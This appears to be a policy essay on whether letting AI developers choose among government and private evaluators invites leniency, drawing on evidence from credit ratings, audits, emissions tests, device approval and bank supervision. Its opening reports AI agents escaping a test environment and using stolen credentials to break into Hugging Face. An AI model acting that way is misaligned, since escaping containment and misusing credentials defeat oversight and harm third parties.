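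In July, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found breaches of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the reason given was how he had communicated with METR, that talking to METR was his job, and that nobody had given him further details. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI models' behaviour open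 to monitoring, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee might believe an investigator needs a document that the company believes the employee has no right to share. Without knowing what Korbak shared, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI enforced an ordinary rule or punished someone for being too helpful.

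The dismissals' effect on other employees doesn't depend entirely on who was right. Someone who has seen a colleague fired after talking to METR, and doesn't know what was allowed, will probably say less. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. The approved list OpenAI introduced in November might help, since people on it at least know they may talk. But it could also keep evaluators away from the employees with the most to tell them.

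Five weeks after the dismissals, OpenAI chose METR as one of the four embedded assessors, so it did not drop an evaluator that had investigated it. If OpenAI wanted to limit what METR learned, controlling METR's conversations with employees would be less conspicuous than dropping METR.

### Proposals to license private regulators

Some proposals would make choice among private bodies official policy. The best-known is *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. A government would decide what results it wanted, such as a maximum rate for a type of accident, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of them but could choose which. The regulators would compete by finding cheaper or better ways to meet the government's targets.

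Hadfield and Clark knew that companies might prefer the most lenient regulator. They proposed that the government check whether each regulator's clients were meeting the targets, and take away its licence if they weren't. Regulators could then compete on price or convenience, but one that let standards slip could no longer operate.

Judging regulators by results should work reasonably well for harms that happen often enough to measure, but it works badly for rare catastrophes. Suppose each developer under a strict regulator has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a year, and each developer under a lenient one has a 1% chance. If each regulator has five clients for five years, the strict one has a 97.5% chance of a clean record and the lenient one has a 78% chance, even though its clients are ten times as dangerous. A government that waited for results would usually renew both licences,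 so for these risks it would also need to inspect the regulators' methods.

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed voluntary certification of AI models. Under the original bill, the state's attorney general would have approved private organisations to issue the certificates. A developer with a certificate would have gained a defence if someone sued it over an injury or damage to property. Later bills generally call such certifiers independent verification organisations.

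The bill protected against leniency mostly through the approval process. Applicants had to show how they would keep risks acceptable and stay independent of the industry. The attorney general could withdraw approval if an organisation ignored its own plan, lost its independence, relied on outdated methods or certified a model that went on to cause serious harm. The first three grounds allowed the attorney general to act before any serious harm occurred.

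But the legal defence would have been the same whichever organisation issued the certificate. Developers would have had a strong reason to pick the most lenient one the attorney general still tolerated, and the strictest would have had few clients. The rigour of testing would then have depended on how high the attorney general set the minimum and how quickly the office noticed organisations falling below it.

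### Paying regulators to be vigilant

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, asked how a government should pay private regulators in a market like Hadfield and Clark's. They used evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy whichever strategies have been doing better. They mainly warn that bounties, which pay a regulator only when it catches unsafe behaviour, can fail to encourage effort. In their model, AI companies learn to behave safely when they face a careful regulator and take risks when they face a careless one, so the careful regulator catches nobody and earns nothing.

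Suppose, using invented numbers, that careful work costs a regulator 2 and catches 90% of unsafe developers, while careless work costs nothing extra and catches 30%. The bounty is 10. If developers were unsafe regardless, careful work would earn 9 − 2 = 7 and careless work 3. Once developers adapt, careful work earns no bounty and still costs 2, while careless work still earns 3, so regulators become careless and developers become unsafe.

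Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. Suppose the payment is again 10 and the government discovers half of all misses. A careful regulator whose client behaves safely earns 10 − 2 = 8. A careless one misses 70% of unsafe clients and loses its payment for half of those, so it averages 6.5, which is now less than the careful regulator earns.

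In this example, careful work is worthwhile for regulators only if the government discovers more than about 29% of misses. If developers can shop around and careless regulators attract extra business worth 3, the government has to discover more than 71%. A larger payment would lower both figures because regulators would have more to lose, but no payment helps if the government never discovers any misses.

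This scheme therefore needs a competent government tester to re-examine models that private regulators have passed, often and well enough to worry those regulators. If governments used private regulators as a reason to cut UK AISI or CAISI, they would remove the body most able to make the payments work.

### When private work replaces a government test

METR's work on Anthropic shows what a private evaluator can add. On 5 November 2026 it reported that Anthropic was using AI to speed up its model development significantly. NPR says the report raised concern about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and some people called for new regulation. METR's staff had access to Anthropic's offices when it published the report. It takes no money from the company and has specialised in measuring this ability for years. The finding would have been harder to get from CAISI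 if White House officials really did tell it to stop publishing.

Private evaluators can also work where diplomacy denies a government access. The White House's September request was aimed at UK AISI, not at private American evaluators. METR is therefore useful when Britain loses access, but its availability also makes that loss easier for others to overlook.

The White House accord offers the strongest case for calling private evaluation a substitute for government testing, because a developer can satisfy the accord without giving any government institute access to its model. Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presented its pilot as meeting its commitments under the accord. For a developer that wants to limit outside scrutiny, a six-week review of some internal evaluations is much less trouble than testing by a state body that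 asks for a model with its safeguards off and reports to ministers.

The replacement may also be much smaller. *Frontier AI Auditing* put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo at 15 to 20, compared with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year for UK AISI. METR's new funding narrows that gap, though donors may spread their commitments over several years.

Developers can find respectable reasons to prefer one private evaluator to another. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members have put a lot of money and effort into AI safety. A company might sincerely want an evaluator without such ties, or it might use those ties as an excuse to avoid a demanding evaluator.

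Private evaluators have had little practice checking government testers. METR once expected to support them instead. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it invited interest from people who might help governments or other auditors carry out tests that METR had designed. UK AISI plans to reverse the roles by asking METR to review UK AISI's own July 2026 incident. METR has the technical skill to do this, but it lists UK AISI among its funders and also earns a small part of its income from the EU AI Office. Its policy is to disclose any conflict of interest that it can't remove, and reviewing UK AISI would create one.

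## What happened where firms chose private examiners?

AI testers have published too few results for anyone to measure whether they write milder reports when developers can choose among them. Older industries have longer records. Companies that sell bonds choose their rating agencies, companies that publish accounts choose their auditors, and drivers choose who tests their exhaust. In all three cases, the examined party usually pays.

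### A third agency for corporate bonds

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA at the top to D for default. Agencies sold their ratings to investors until the early 1970s, when they began charging borrowers instead, around the time cheap photocopying let investors share ratings for free. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the business until a smaller agency, Fitch, expanded through mergers. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

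Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to study how the older agencies responded between 1995 and 2006. Where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, about one firm in five had a rating one step better. When they followed the same firms over time and allowed for changes in the firms' finances, the estimate fell to one in nine and was only marginally significant.

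The ratings also became worse at predicting default. Many pension funds and insurers are allowed to hold only "investment grade" bonds, a rating that should separate safer firms from those much more likely to default. In one version of the analysis, firms rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms rated above that line where Fitch's share was low, but 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

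Issuers could not have caused this by hiding bad ratings, because S&P and Moody's rate almost every taxable corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, even if the issuer refuses to pay. Becker and Milbourn think that competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, so the agencies had less reason to protect their reputations. They may have catered to issuers, or they may just have put less effort into their ratings.

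But Fitch did not choose its industries at random. If something about an industry both attracted Fitch and raised ratings, Fitch's share and the ratings would rise together without either causing the other. Bae, Kang and Wang re-examined the link using the same measure of competition in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), and they dispute that competition inflated the ratings. Becker and Milbourn had tried to rule out the obvious alternatives. They found that Fitch's growth was unrelated to an industry's profits or its demand for debt. Firms' accounts also predicted default just as well where Fitch was strong, so defaults had not become harder to foresee. These checks are decent evidence that competition inflated the ratings, but they can't rule out a cause nobody measured.

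Results from other ratings markets are also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers government debt from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. Becker and Milbourn also cite a study of insurance companies in which the arrival of a second agency improved the ratings. The number of agencies is evidently a poor predictor of how they will behave.

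### Two top ratings that were worth less than one

Collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) are bundles of loans or bonds that a bank cuts into slices, with the safest slice paid first. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, agencies gave AAA ratings to trillions of dollars of CDOs. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) studied 2,790 CDOs to find out whether banks had picked the more lenient of two honest agencies or the agencies had relaxed their own standards.

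For deals rated AAA by only Moody's or only S&P, the odds of breaching the conditions written into their own contracts were about a quarter to a third of the odds for deals rated AAA by both. Investors seem to have expected the single-rated deals to be riskier, since they demanded about 0.05 percentage points more interest on them. That would make sense if the agencies were honest and banks shopped among them, because the second agency would probably have turned the single-rated deals down.

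Benmelech and Dlugosz had found the opposite in *Credit Rating Crisis 2009*, where slices with one rating were more likely to be downgraded. Griffin and colleagues reply that that paper's data stop in January 2008, before much of the damage, while theirs run to June 2010. But only 11% of the deals in their sample had a single rating, and these may have been unusual in other ways.

The better evidence comes from 716 deals with workings from both agencies. Their estimates of how likely the same collateral was to default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how closely defaults would be correlated differed by 57%. By a common measure, these differences should have changed the size of the AAA slice by about 10%. Yet in the wider sample, the agencies' ratings matched for 96%, by value, of the slices that both rated and at least one rated AAA.

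The agencies narrowed the gap between their models' results by making adjustments outside the models. When Moody's model allowed a AAA slice 10% larger than S&P's did, S&P added about 7% to its own figure. When S&P's model allowed a slice 10% larger than Moody's did, Moody's added about 3.5%.

Larger adjustments predicted larger downgrades later. If the agencies had adjusted for good reasons, such as facts their models left out, the adjusted deals should have held up. S&P also later made more severe downgrades than Moody's on the deals whose collateral it had originally considered riskier, which suggests that it had set aside a sound first judgement.

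Bankers could tell each agency what the other was likely to accept. Before the reforms that followed the crisis, they could also pay a small fee to break a contract and keep an unwelcome rating from being published. Eric Kolchinsky, a former manager at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the crisis about refusing one especially doubtful deal. The banker went to another agency and still got two AAA ratings.

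Griffin and colleagues treat shopping and catering as connected, because an agency has a reason to cater only if its client can shop. Most investors in these deals saw two ratings, as they would under the rule that worked best in Bolton and colleagues' model. But that rule also stops the client from dropping an agency. Without that protection, the stricter agency moved towards the more lenient one, and the second rating added little.

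### An agency that investors paid

Egan-Jones, a small American agency, sold its ratings to investors instead of issuers. Xia compared S&P's ratings of each firm before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it (*Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, 2014). S&P's ratings responded more to changes in credit risk after Egan-Jones began its coverage, and S&P's rating changes carried more information.

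Here a new competitor improved S&P's work, whereas Becker and Milbourn found that Fitch's growth made it worse. The obvious difference is that issuers could not switch to Egan-Jones to get a kinder rating, while investors could use its ratings to notice when S&P was slow. Egan-Jones may also have chosen firms that were about to attract more attention generally, in which case some of the improvement would have happened anyway.

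In *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou (2025) found that S&P, which issuers pay, was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Fitch, which issuers also pay, was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. A rival can apparently keep a better examiner alert even if the rival's own work is worse, provided the rival doesn't depend on the same clients.

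### What would the other auditor have said?

An auditor checks a company's accounts and may give an unfavourable opinion, such as a warning that the company might not survive the next year. Companies that change auditors often get another bad opinion from the new one. This doesn't show that shopping for opinions is useless, because struggling companies are more likely both to change auditors and to deserve a bad opinion. To measure the effect of switching, we would have to compare the new auditor's opinion with the one the same company would have received had it stayed, which nobody can observe.

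Clive Lennox worked out how to estimate it, first with British data in 2000. The method has three steps:

1. Build a statistical model of audit opinions from facts such as a company's finances and its previous opinion, allowing a change of auditor to help some companies more than others.
2. Predict each company's chance of an unfavourable opinion twice, once with its existing auditor and once with a new one.
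3. Check whether companies tend to make the choice with the lower predicted chance.

In a hypothetical group of 100 struggling companies, each has a 60% chance of a bad opinion if it keeps its auditor and a 45% chance if it switches. If all of them switch, about 45 get bad opinions instead of about 60, so switching spares about 15 of them. Comparing them only with healthy companies, which get far fewer bad opinions, would make switching look pointless.

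The British companies' choices followed the predictions. *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) then applied the method to American companies that dismissed their auditors in 1996–98, and estimated that shopping motivated 17% of the dismissals. Those dismissals came later in the reporting period than the others, when a company presumably had a better idea of what its auditor would write. The estimate depends on how well the model approximates the auditor's judgement, and an auditor may know damaging things that don't appear in the data.

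Companies with more to fear shopped more often. A study of distressed American firms, published in a journal of the American Accounting Association, found that most of them shopped and that this benefited managers at the expense of auditors' independence and investors' interests. The study counted both staying with an auditor and leaving one as possible forms of shopping. A developer that keeps the same AI tester for years may likewise be doing so because the tester is lenient.

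Some companies leave because their examiner is wrong. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches (2019)* used American data from 2000 to 2017 to study companies that avoided a warning that they might not survive by moving between offices of the same audit firm. They tended to be at low risk of bankruptcy and chose offices that seldom raised false alarms. Their later accounts were also of higher quality than those of companies that tried to avoid a warning this way and failed. They seem to have been looking for accuracy. The offices differed enough to be worth choosing between, even though they belonged to one firm and presumably shared manuals and training.

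### Emissions tests in New York and Chile

New York State sets the price that private garages charge to test cars' emissions, at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages can't compete on price, but they can compete by letting cars pass. Passing a car also helps a garage keep a customer who may spend thousands of dollars a year on repairs. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

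In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million car tests at more than 11,000 garages from 2007 to 2010. They found that each extra competitor within 0.2 miles of a garage raised a car's chance of passing by roughly 0.1 percentage points, after adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage. About 7% of cars failed, so with one more competitor nearby, about one in every 100 cars that would have failed passed instead.

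The effect is tiny, but it appeared where cheating would pay and was missing where it would not:

- Garages that tested only one organisation's vehicles, such as a city government's, did not become more lenient when they had neighbours.
- Competition made no difference for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switched garages.
- Newer cars, for which the rules made a common way of faking a pass harder, showed almost no effect.
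- New garages, which needed to win customers, responded about four times as strongly as established ones.

Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, found a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may test vehicles in each town. About half the towns have only one. They used more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles to follow 13 places where the government let in another firm. At the existing stations, the share of vehicles passing the whole inspection rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The share passing the emissions part rose by 5 points from about 90%, which halved the number of rejections.

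Nearly all of the increase came when a town went from one firm to two. Further competitors added little, which probably explains the tiny effect in New York, where most drivers already had several garages nearby to choose from. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, a city with many stations, they also found almost no effect.

Chile's stations had good reasons to be honest. They weren't allowed to do repairs, so they had no repair business to protect. Officials made unannounced visits every week and could end a firm's concession. Two competing stations would also have split the same drivers whether both were honest or both were dishonest, and honesty wouldn't have put their concessions at risk. The stations still became lenient, and their pass rates began to rise about six months before the new rival opened. The size of the effect is less certain, because the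 estimates shrink and become noisier if the analysis leaves out each station's long-term trend.

### Who pays, and who can leave

None of these studies assigned examiners at random, as an experiment with factory auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat did. Their results fit together better when compared by who pays and who can leave than by how many examiners there are. The second Chilean station mattered because it gave drivers an alternative. Fleet vehicles in New York had no such choice, and extra garages nearby made no difference for them. Egan-Jones gave issuers no new agency to hire, and the quality of S&P's ratings improved.

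| Examiner | Who pays | How a client can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate bond raters | Mostly the issuer | Barely; S&P and Moody's rate the bond anyway |
| CDO raters | The issuer | Withhold information or use another agency |
| Company auditors | The company | Change auditor |
| New York garages | The driver, at a fixed price | Go to another garage |
| A Chilean town's only station | The driver, at a fixed price | Travel to another town |
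| Government AI testers | Taxpayers | Refuse access, in most cases |
| Private AI evaluators | Donors, developers or both | Refuse access or hire another |

Corporate bond ratings seem to have worsened even though issuers could hardly avoid them. Issuers could still withhold their fees, and an agency that expected less future income had less reason to keep its ratings accurate. Payment by clients may therefore do some harm even where they can't hide the result.

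### Do AI testers face the same pressures?

Public funding may not be enough to keep AI testers from being lenient. The New York garages earned little from the test itself and were lenient mainly to keep the customer. A government institute has a similar motive, because it wants to keep its access to the developer's next model. Fixed prices also left the garages to compete only on service and leniency. Government testers have no price to cut either, so they can attract developers only through things like speed, secrecy and a narrower scope, which would be a mix of good service and leniency.

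Public examiners can be stricter. Barahona and colleagues cite earlier work in California in which state officials rejected vehicles more than twice as often as private stations did. But drivers had to get their cars tested, while most AI developers can refuse testing.

Having only a few AI testers is not reassuring in itself, since most of the damage in Chile came when a town got its second station. The comparison is imperfect because a Chilean town's only station had power over its drivers before a rival arrived. A lone AI tester never had that power over developers, so it had less to lose when a second appeared. The second tester gives a developer a respectable alternative to skipping the test.

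Having few developers probably makes the problem worse, because losing one client would hurt an AI tester more than losing one driver hurts a garage. CAISI has announced agreements with only five companies. Griffin and colleagues cite research on mortgage-backed securities which found that larger issuers got more favourable ratings and that their securities then performed worse. If AI testers behave like rating agencies, the leading developers should get the gentlest treatment, although their models most need rigorous testing.

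A tester that needs nothing from developers could do for AI what Egan-Jones did for bonds, and large customers or insurers might pay for it. But Egan-Jones could work from companies' published accounts. An unreleased AI model is more like a CDO, which outsiders could not rate without the bank's information. An independent tester would therefore have to wait until the model was released. It could still embarrass an earlier tester by finding something missed before release, and that risk might make the earlier tester more careful.

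Researchers are unlikely to repeat the New York or Chilean studies with AI, because AI tests are few and seldom end in a pass or fail. Even if the tests did end that way, 40 results before a change and 40 after it would be too few to reliably detect a rise in the pass rate from 90% to 95%, because the standard error of the difference is about 6 points. Griffin and colleagues' approach is more promising, because it compares two examiners' internal work on the same product. UK AISI and CAISI have both tested several of the same models, so they could check whether either one's published conclusions were milder than its raw results.

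## What happened where firms chose among public authorities?

Vehicle authorities and bank supervisors are part of the state, so they resemble national AI institutes more than garages or audit firms do. European carmakers have long been able to choose which country approves a new model, and American banks which agencies supervise them. Makers of medical devices also choose their examiners, which are mostly private organisations but must be appointed by a government.

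### One country's approval for the whole European Union

A manufacturer that wants to sell a new type of car in the EU needs type approval, in which a national authority confirms that the design meets safety and environmental rules. In 2015 the EU had 28 such authorities. A manufacturer could apply to any of them, and the approval was valid in every member state. It usually also chose the "technical service", the organisation that tests the car on the authority's behalf. The authority could object but seldom did. Many tests took place in the manufacturer's own laboratory, with the technical service supervising.

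On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected emissions tests and turned the cars' emissions controls fully on only during testing. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The European Parliament's *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017) examined why Europe's authorities had missed this.

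The inquiry found that manufacturers had ample opportunity to shop among authorities. Authorities interpreted the common rules differently and covered part of their costs with manufacturers' fees. Witnesses said manufacturers could choose an authority for its flexible reading of the rules, but also for its speed, fees, technical speciality or languages. In many cases the choice simply reflected geography or history.

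An authority that rejected a car had to notify the others, but countries disagreed about whether the manufacturer could then apply elsewhere. Formal rejections were very rare anyway, because a manufacturer that expected one would stop the process first.

Still, the Volkswagen scandal is poor evidence that shopping among authorities caused the harm. The vast majority of diesel cars emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory, so a few lenient authorities can't explain the high emissions. Carmakers had no strict European authority to avoid. Every authority relied on the same laboratory test for approval, and none had searched for cheating software before September 2015, although the responsible authorities had known about the gap between road and laboratory emissions since at least 2004–05.

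There is better evidence that governments protected their car industries. When the European Commission proposed limits for a new on-road test, 11 countries, nearly all with car factories, opposed the stricter version. The compromise let new cars emit 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road for several years, although the legal limit was 80. Because these governments weakened the rule for everyone, no manufacturer had to switch authorities to benefit.

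The EPA was harder for Volkswagen to avoid, because a European approval did not entitle the company to sell cars in the United States. The agency also had less reason to please manufacturers, since it passed their fees to the Treasury and Congress set its budget. It tested cars from production lines and others borrowed from private owners, while some European countries had never tested a car already in use.

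The EU responded with Regulation 2018/858, which took effect on 1 September 2020. According to Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation, the regulation provides for evaluations of the national authorities and lets the Commission fine manufacturers up to €30,000 for each non-compliant vehicle. A fine covering 100,000 such cars could reach €3 billion. EUbusiness adds that the technical services now face regular independent audits.

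Most politicians would not accept a more centralised system. The Greens wanted an independent EU agency, but Greens/EFA's *Automotive industry* (2017) records that the proposal failed in committee. Manufacturers can still choose their authority, and its approval is still valid throughout the EU. The reform mainly makes it more likely that someone other than that authority will catch a bad approval. Outside checks were weak before the reform, because only the authority that had approved a car could effectively withdraw the approval. Eighteen months after the scandal broke, no member state had withdrawn one.

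### A hip implant that did not exist

Many medical devices need a certificate from a "notified body" before they go on sale in the EU. A national government appoints each notified body, but the manufacturer chooses which one to use and pays it. As with cars, one certificate allows sale throughout the EU. In 2012 there were more than 70 notified bodies.

In 2012, reporters from the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph posed as the makers of a new metal hip. They had based the fictitious implant on a real one that had been recalled worldwide, and their paperwork stated that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal in the body. They asked 14 notified bodies in five countries for quotes, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012). The bodies competed on price, speed and the success rates they promised.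 Only a few would have insisted on a clinical study, and one in Hungary said its clients rarely if ever failed.

Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* says that bodies in Slovakia and the Czech Republic provisionally accepted the hip implant, and that the fee depended on whether the device passed. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes a meeting in Seoul about a European licence. Three legally separate companies in South Korea worked under one umbrella organisation. One assessed devices for the European market, and the other two advised manufacturers on how to enter it.

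The hip had received only provisional approval, and a full assessment might have kept it from being certified. But a manufacturer needs only one lenient body, and it can easily look for one by asking for quotations. If each of 70 bodies had a 2% chance of being willing to pass a dangerous device, there would be a 76% chance that at least one was willing.

The EU replaced the old law with Regulation 2017/745, which applied from May 2021. Every notified body had to qualify again, and experts from the Commission and other member states joined the national authority in assessing it. The regulation also requires stronger clinical evidence and bans manufacturers from applying to two bodies at once, but they can still choose which body to use.

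Stricter oversight brought long delays because fewer bodies qualified and each assessment took more work. These two effects multiply, so if half the bodies drop out and the rest take twice as long over each device, they complete a quarter as many assessments. In 2023 the EU extended the deadline for manufacturers with old certificates from 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. Without the extension, hospitals might have lost devices they needed.

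AI testing could run into this problem sooner because there are so few capable testers. A hip implant may stay on sale for years, so its maker can perhaps accept a long wait, but a developer that releases a model every ten weeks would probably skip the test.

### Same bank, different examiner

In the European cases, manufacturers chose their examiners and may have taken weaker products to the more lenient ones, so those cases don't show how much the examiners themselves differed. American bank supervision allows a fairer comparison.

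A state-chartered bank has a state supervisor, its state's banking department, and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Under rules that followed a 1994 law, the two supervisors take turns examining most of these banks, every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. Each examination produces a rating from 1, for a sound bank, to 5, for one in serious trouble. Because the turns follow a set schedule, a bank cannot choose the more lenient supervisor for the years when it is doing badly.

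*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare the ratings that the same banks received between 1996 and 2010. Although federal and state examiners used the same rules, federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades. State examiners partly reversed the federal decisions, making 55% of the upgrades. The gap was widest in ratings of a bank's management, which is probably the hardest thing to judge objectively.

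The evidence suggests that the federal examiners were not too harsh. The gap between state and federal ratings was larger in states where more banks failed, and banks that had received much better ratings from the state than from the federal examiners were more likely to get into severe difficulty later. Federal examinations also did not slow the growth of banks' lending.

In *Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) instead compared bank ratings with those that public data would predict. They also found that lenient ratings preceded more bad loans, but in their data, tough ratings did slow banks' growth. Some examiners were consistently stricter than others, so a company can face different standards even within one authority.

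The state supervisors' association sent Agarwal and colleagues formal comments on an early draft (CSBS, 2012). The findings call for some caution because two of the four researchers worked for Federal Reserve banks at the time, and the Federal Reserve was one of the supervisors they compared. But they found that the FDIC's examiners, like the Federal Reserve's, were tougher than the states'.

Concern for local jobs seems to explain much of the states' leniency. The gap between state and federal ratings grew by about half when local unemployment was one standard deviation higher. The gap was smaller where the state spent more of its budget on training. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for corruption as an explanation, or for the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped to work for the banks. The gap was wider for large banks, which pay the states higher fees, employ more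 people and can leave more easily, and it is hard to tell which of these mattered.

The start of the rotation is perhaps the most useful part of the study for AI testing. Before then, state and federal supervisors both oversaw each bank in every period. After they began to alternate, the banks' ratings improved compared with those of similar banks under other federal agencies, and the banks held slightly less capital. The number of supervisors stayed the same, but the stricter one now examined each bank half as often. If UK AISI and CAISI took turns testing a developer's releases, testing could become less rigorous in the same way. Testing every model together would avoid this but would mean more work for everyone.

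### Banks that changed supervisors

A bank can also change supervisors by switching its charter. National banks answer to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), while state banks answer to their state and either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. A state bank can switch between those two federal agencies by joining or leaving the Federal Reserve System.

Banks changed their main federal supervisor 2,298 times between 1977 and 2003, mostly for ordinary business reasons, according to *Switching primary federal regulators* (Rosen 2005). A third of the changes followed mergers, which often forced two banks with different supervisors to settle on one. Managers usually said they wanted new powers, lower compliance costs or easier expansion across the country. Chase Manhattan, for example, moved its Delaware bank so that it could sell insurance. More recently, *Does Your Bank's Charter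 Align With Its Strategy?* (Alix 2026) cites a lawyer at a firm that works on charter changes, who attributes renewed interest in them to growth plans rather than a view that one regulator is better than another.

Switching can also free a bank from an examiner who is wrong or lazy. *Is Three a Crowd?* (Rosen 2003) describes some examiners as wanting a "quiet life" and discouraging changes that would give them more work. Supervisors also specialise, so a bank that changes strategy may do better under a different supervisor.

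Rosen tested whether switching was harmful by comparing banks' profits and failures before and after. Banks that switched after 1991 became more profitable. Over the whole period, 1.46% of switching banks failed within five years, slightly below the 1.82% predicted from their accounts, though the difference could be chance. Rosen concluded that competition among supervisors had been beneficial. But the evidence that the later switches were safe is weak, because the 0.17% failure rate for banks that switched after 1991 amounts to only one or two banks, and the data end before the financial crisis.

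Supervisors had a financial reason to compete for banks. When Chase Manhattan switched to a state charter in 1995, the OCC lost fees worth 2% of its budget. When the bank's successor switched back in 2004, New York's banking department lost 27% of its revenue.

*The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) found that banks got better ratings after switching supervisors. Simply comparing banks that switched with those that stayed could mislead, because supervisors are supposed to turn away troubled banks. Rezende therefore used differences in supervisors' fees, which give some banks a reason to switch that is unrelated to their health. Ratings improved whether banks moved from national to state supervision or the other way. If only one side were more lenient, only moves to that side should have raised ratings. The pattern suggests that supervisors on both sides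 were more lenient with new arrivals than with similar banks they already supervised.

Rezende also found that banks that had switched failed more often than others with the same rating. Rosen, by contrast, found that banks that switched were no more likely to fail than one would predict from their accounts. These findings can both be true if switching left the banks about as safe as before but made their ratings too favourable. A bank's new rating could then be misleading even if it had an innocent reason for switching.

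Some banks appear to have changed supervisors to avoid a downgrade. Colonial Bank changed supervisors in 1997, 2003 and 2008. Before the 2008 change, the OCC was preparing to downgrade the bank and believed that this was why it left. Colonial failed in 2009.

Regulators responded in 2009 with guidance that a bank's existing rating, even a bad one, should stay in place when the bank switches regulators. Congress added further conditions in 2010, but banks could still choose their regulator.

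### When other places have to accept the result

Letting firms choose their authority did the most harm where one authority's decision automatically applied in other countries. A lenient authority could then attract business from a whole continent, while people outside its own country suffered most of the consequences of its mistakes.

A hypothetical country has 5% of the EU's car buyers. Approving a dirty car does 40 units of harm across the EU, including 2 to the country's own residents. If the approval is valid throughout the EU, it brings the country fees and jobs worth 3, so the country gains 1 from being lenient while the EU as a whole loses 37. If the approval is valid only at home, the authority can sell access to only 5% of the market. If those benefits shrink in proportion, to 0.15, leniency leaves the country 1.85 worse off, so it has a reason to be strict.

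| Examiner | What a favourable result brings | Who bears the cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| National car authority | Sales in every member state | People throughout the EU |
| Notified body | Sales in every member state | Patients throughout the EU |
| State bank supervisor | Cheaper deposit insurance and fewer restrictions | Local customers and the national insurance fund |
| National AI institute | Feedback, reputation and official goodwill | People wherever the model is in use |

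Examiners can be lenient even without automatic acceptance. The emissions gap came mostly from a weak test that every authority used, and state bank examiners were lenient even when a schedule assigned them the bank. But when other authorities automatically accept an approval, the first authority's leniency affects their jurisdictions too. Automatic acceptance also removes the second check that might have caught the mistake, as the EPA did with Volkswagen. Shipping keeps more of that check, because foreign ports can inspect a vessel whatever flag it flies.

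No AI institute's report yet gives a developer entry to another country's market. In most countries, a developer can sell a model without any government test, so it would gain no new customers by finding a lenient institute in Singapore or Seoul. It also can't choose among 27 national authorities in the EU, because the EU put general-purpose models under its AI Office. A developer may still want a favorable report for its reputation, but that is worth much less than permission to sell across a continent.

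Carmakers also had to apply to some authority, so a strict authority lost applications to a more lenient one. An AI developer that avoids a strict institute, by contrast, may not submit its model to any other institute.

State bank examiners were more lenient when local jobs were at risk, and AI institutes could be lenient for similar reasons even if developers couldn't choose among them. Few governments would welcome a report that damaged their own leading AI company. CAISI's published assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 did not harm American companies. A better test of its independence would be an equally detailed public report on an unreleased American model.

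Developers would also have more incentive to shop if governments began accepting each other's results. One institute's report would then be enough everywhere, which would spare developers the repeated tests that Nick Clegg complained about when he was at Meta. But they would have the same reason for seeking a lenient institute that carmakers have had for seeking a lenient authority.

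## What do government testers already coordinate?

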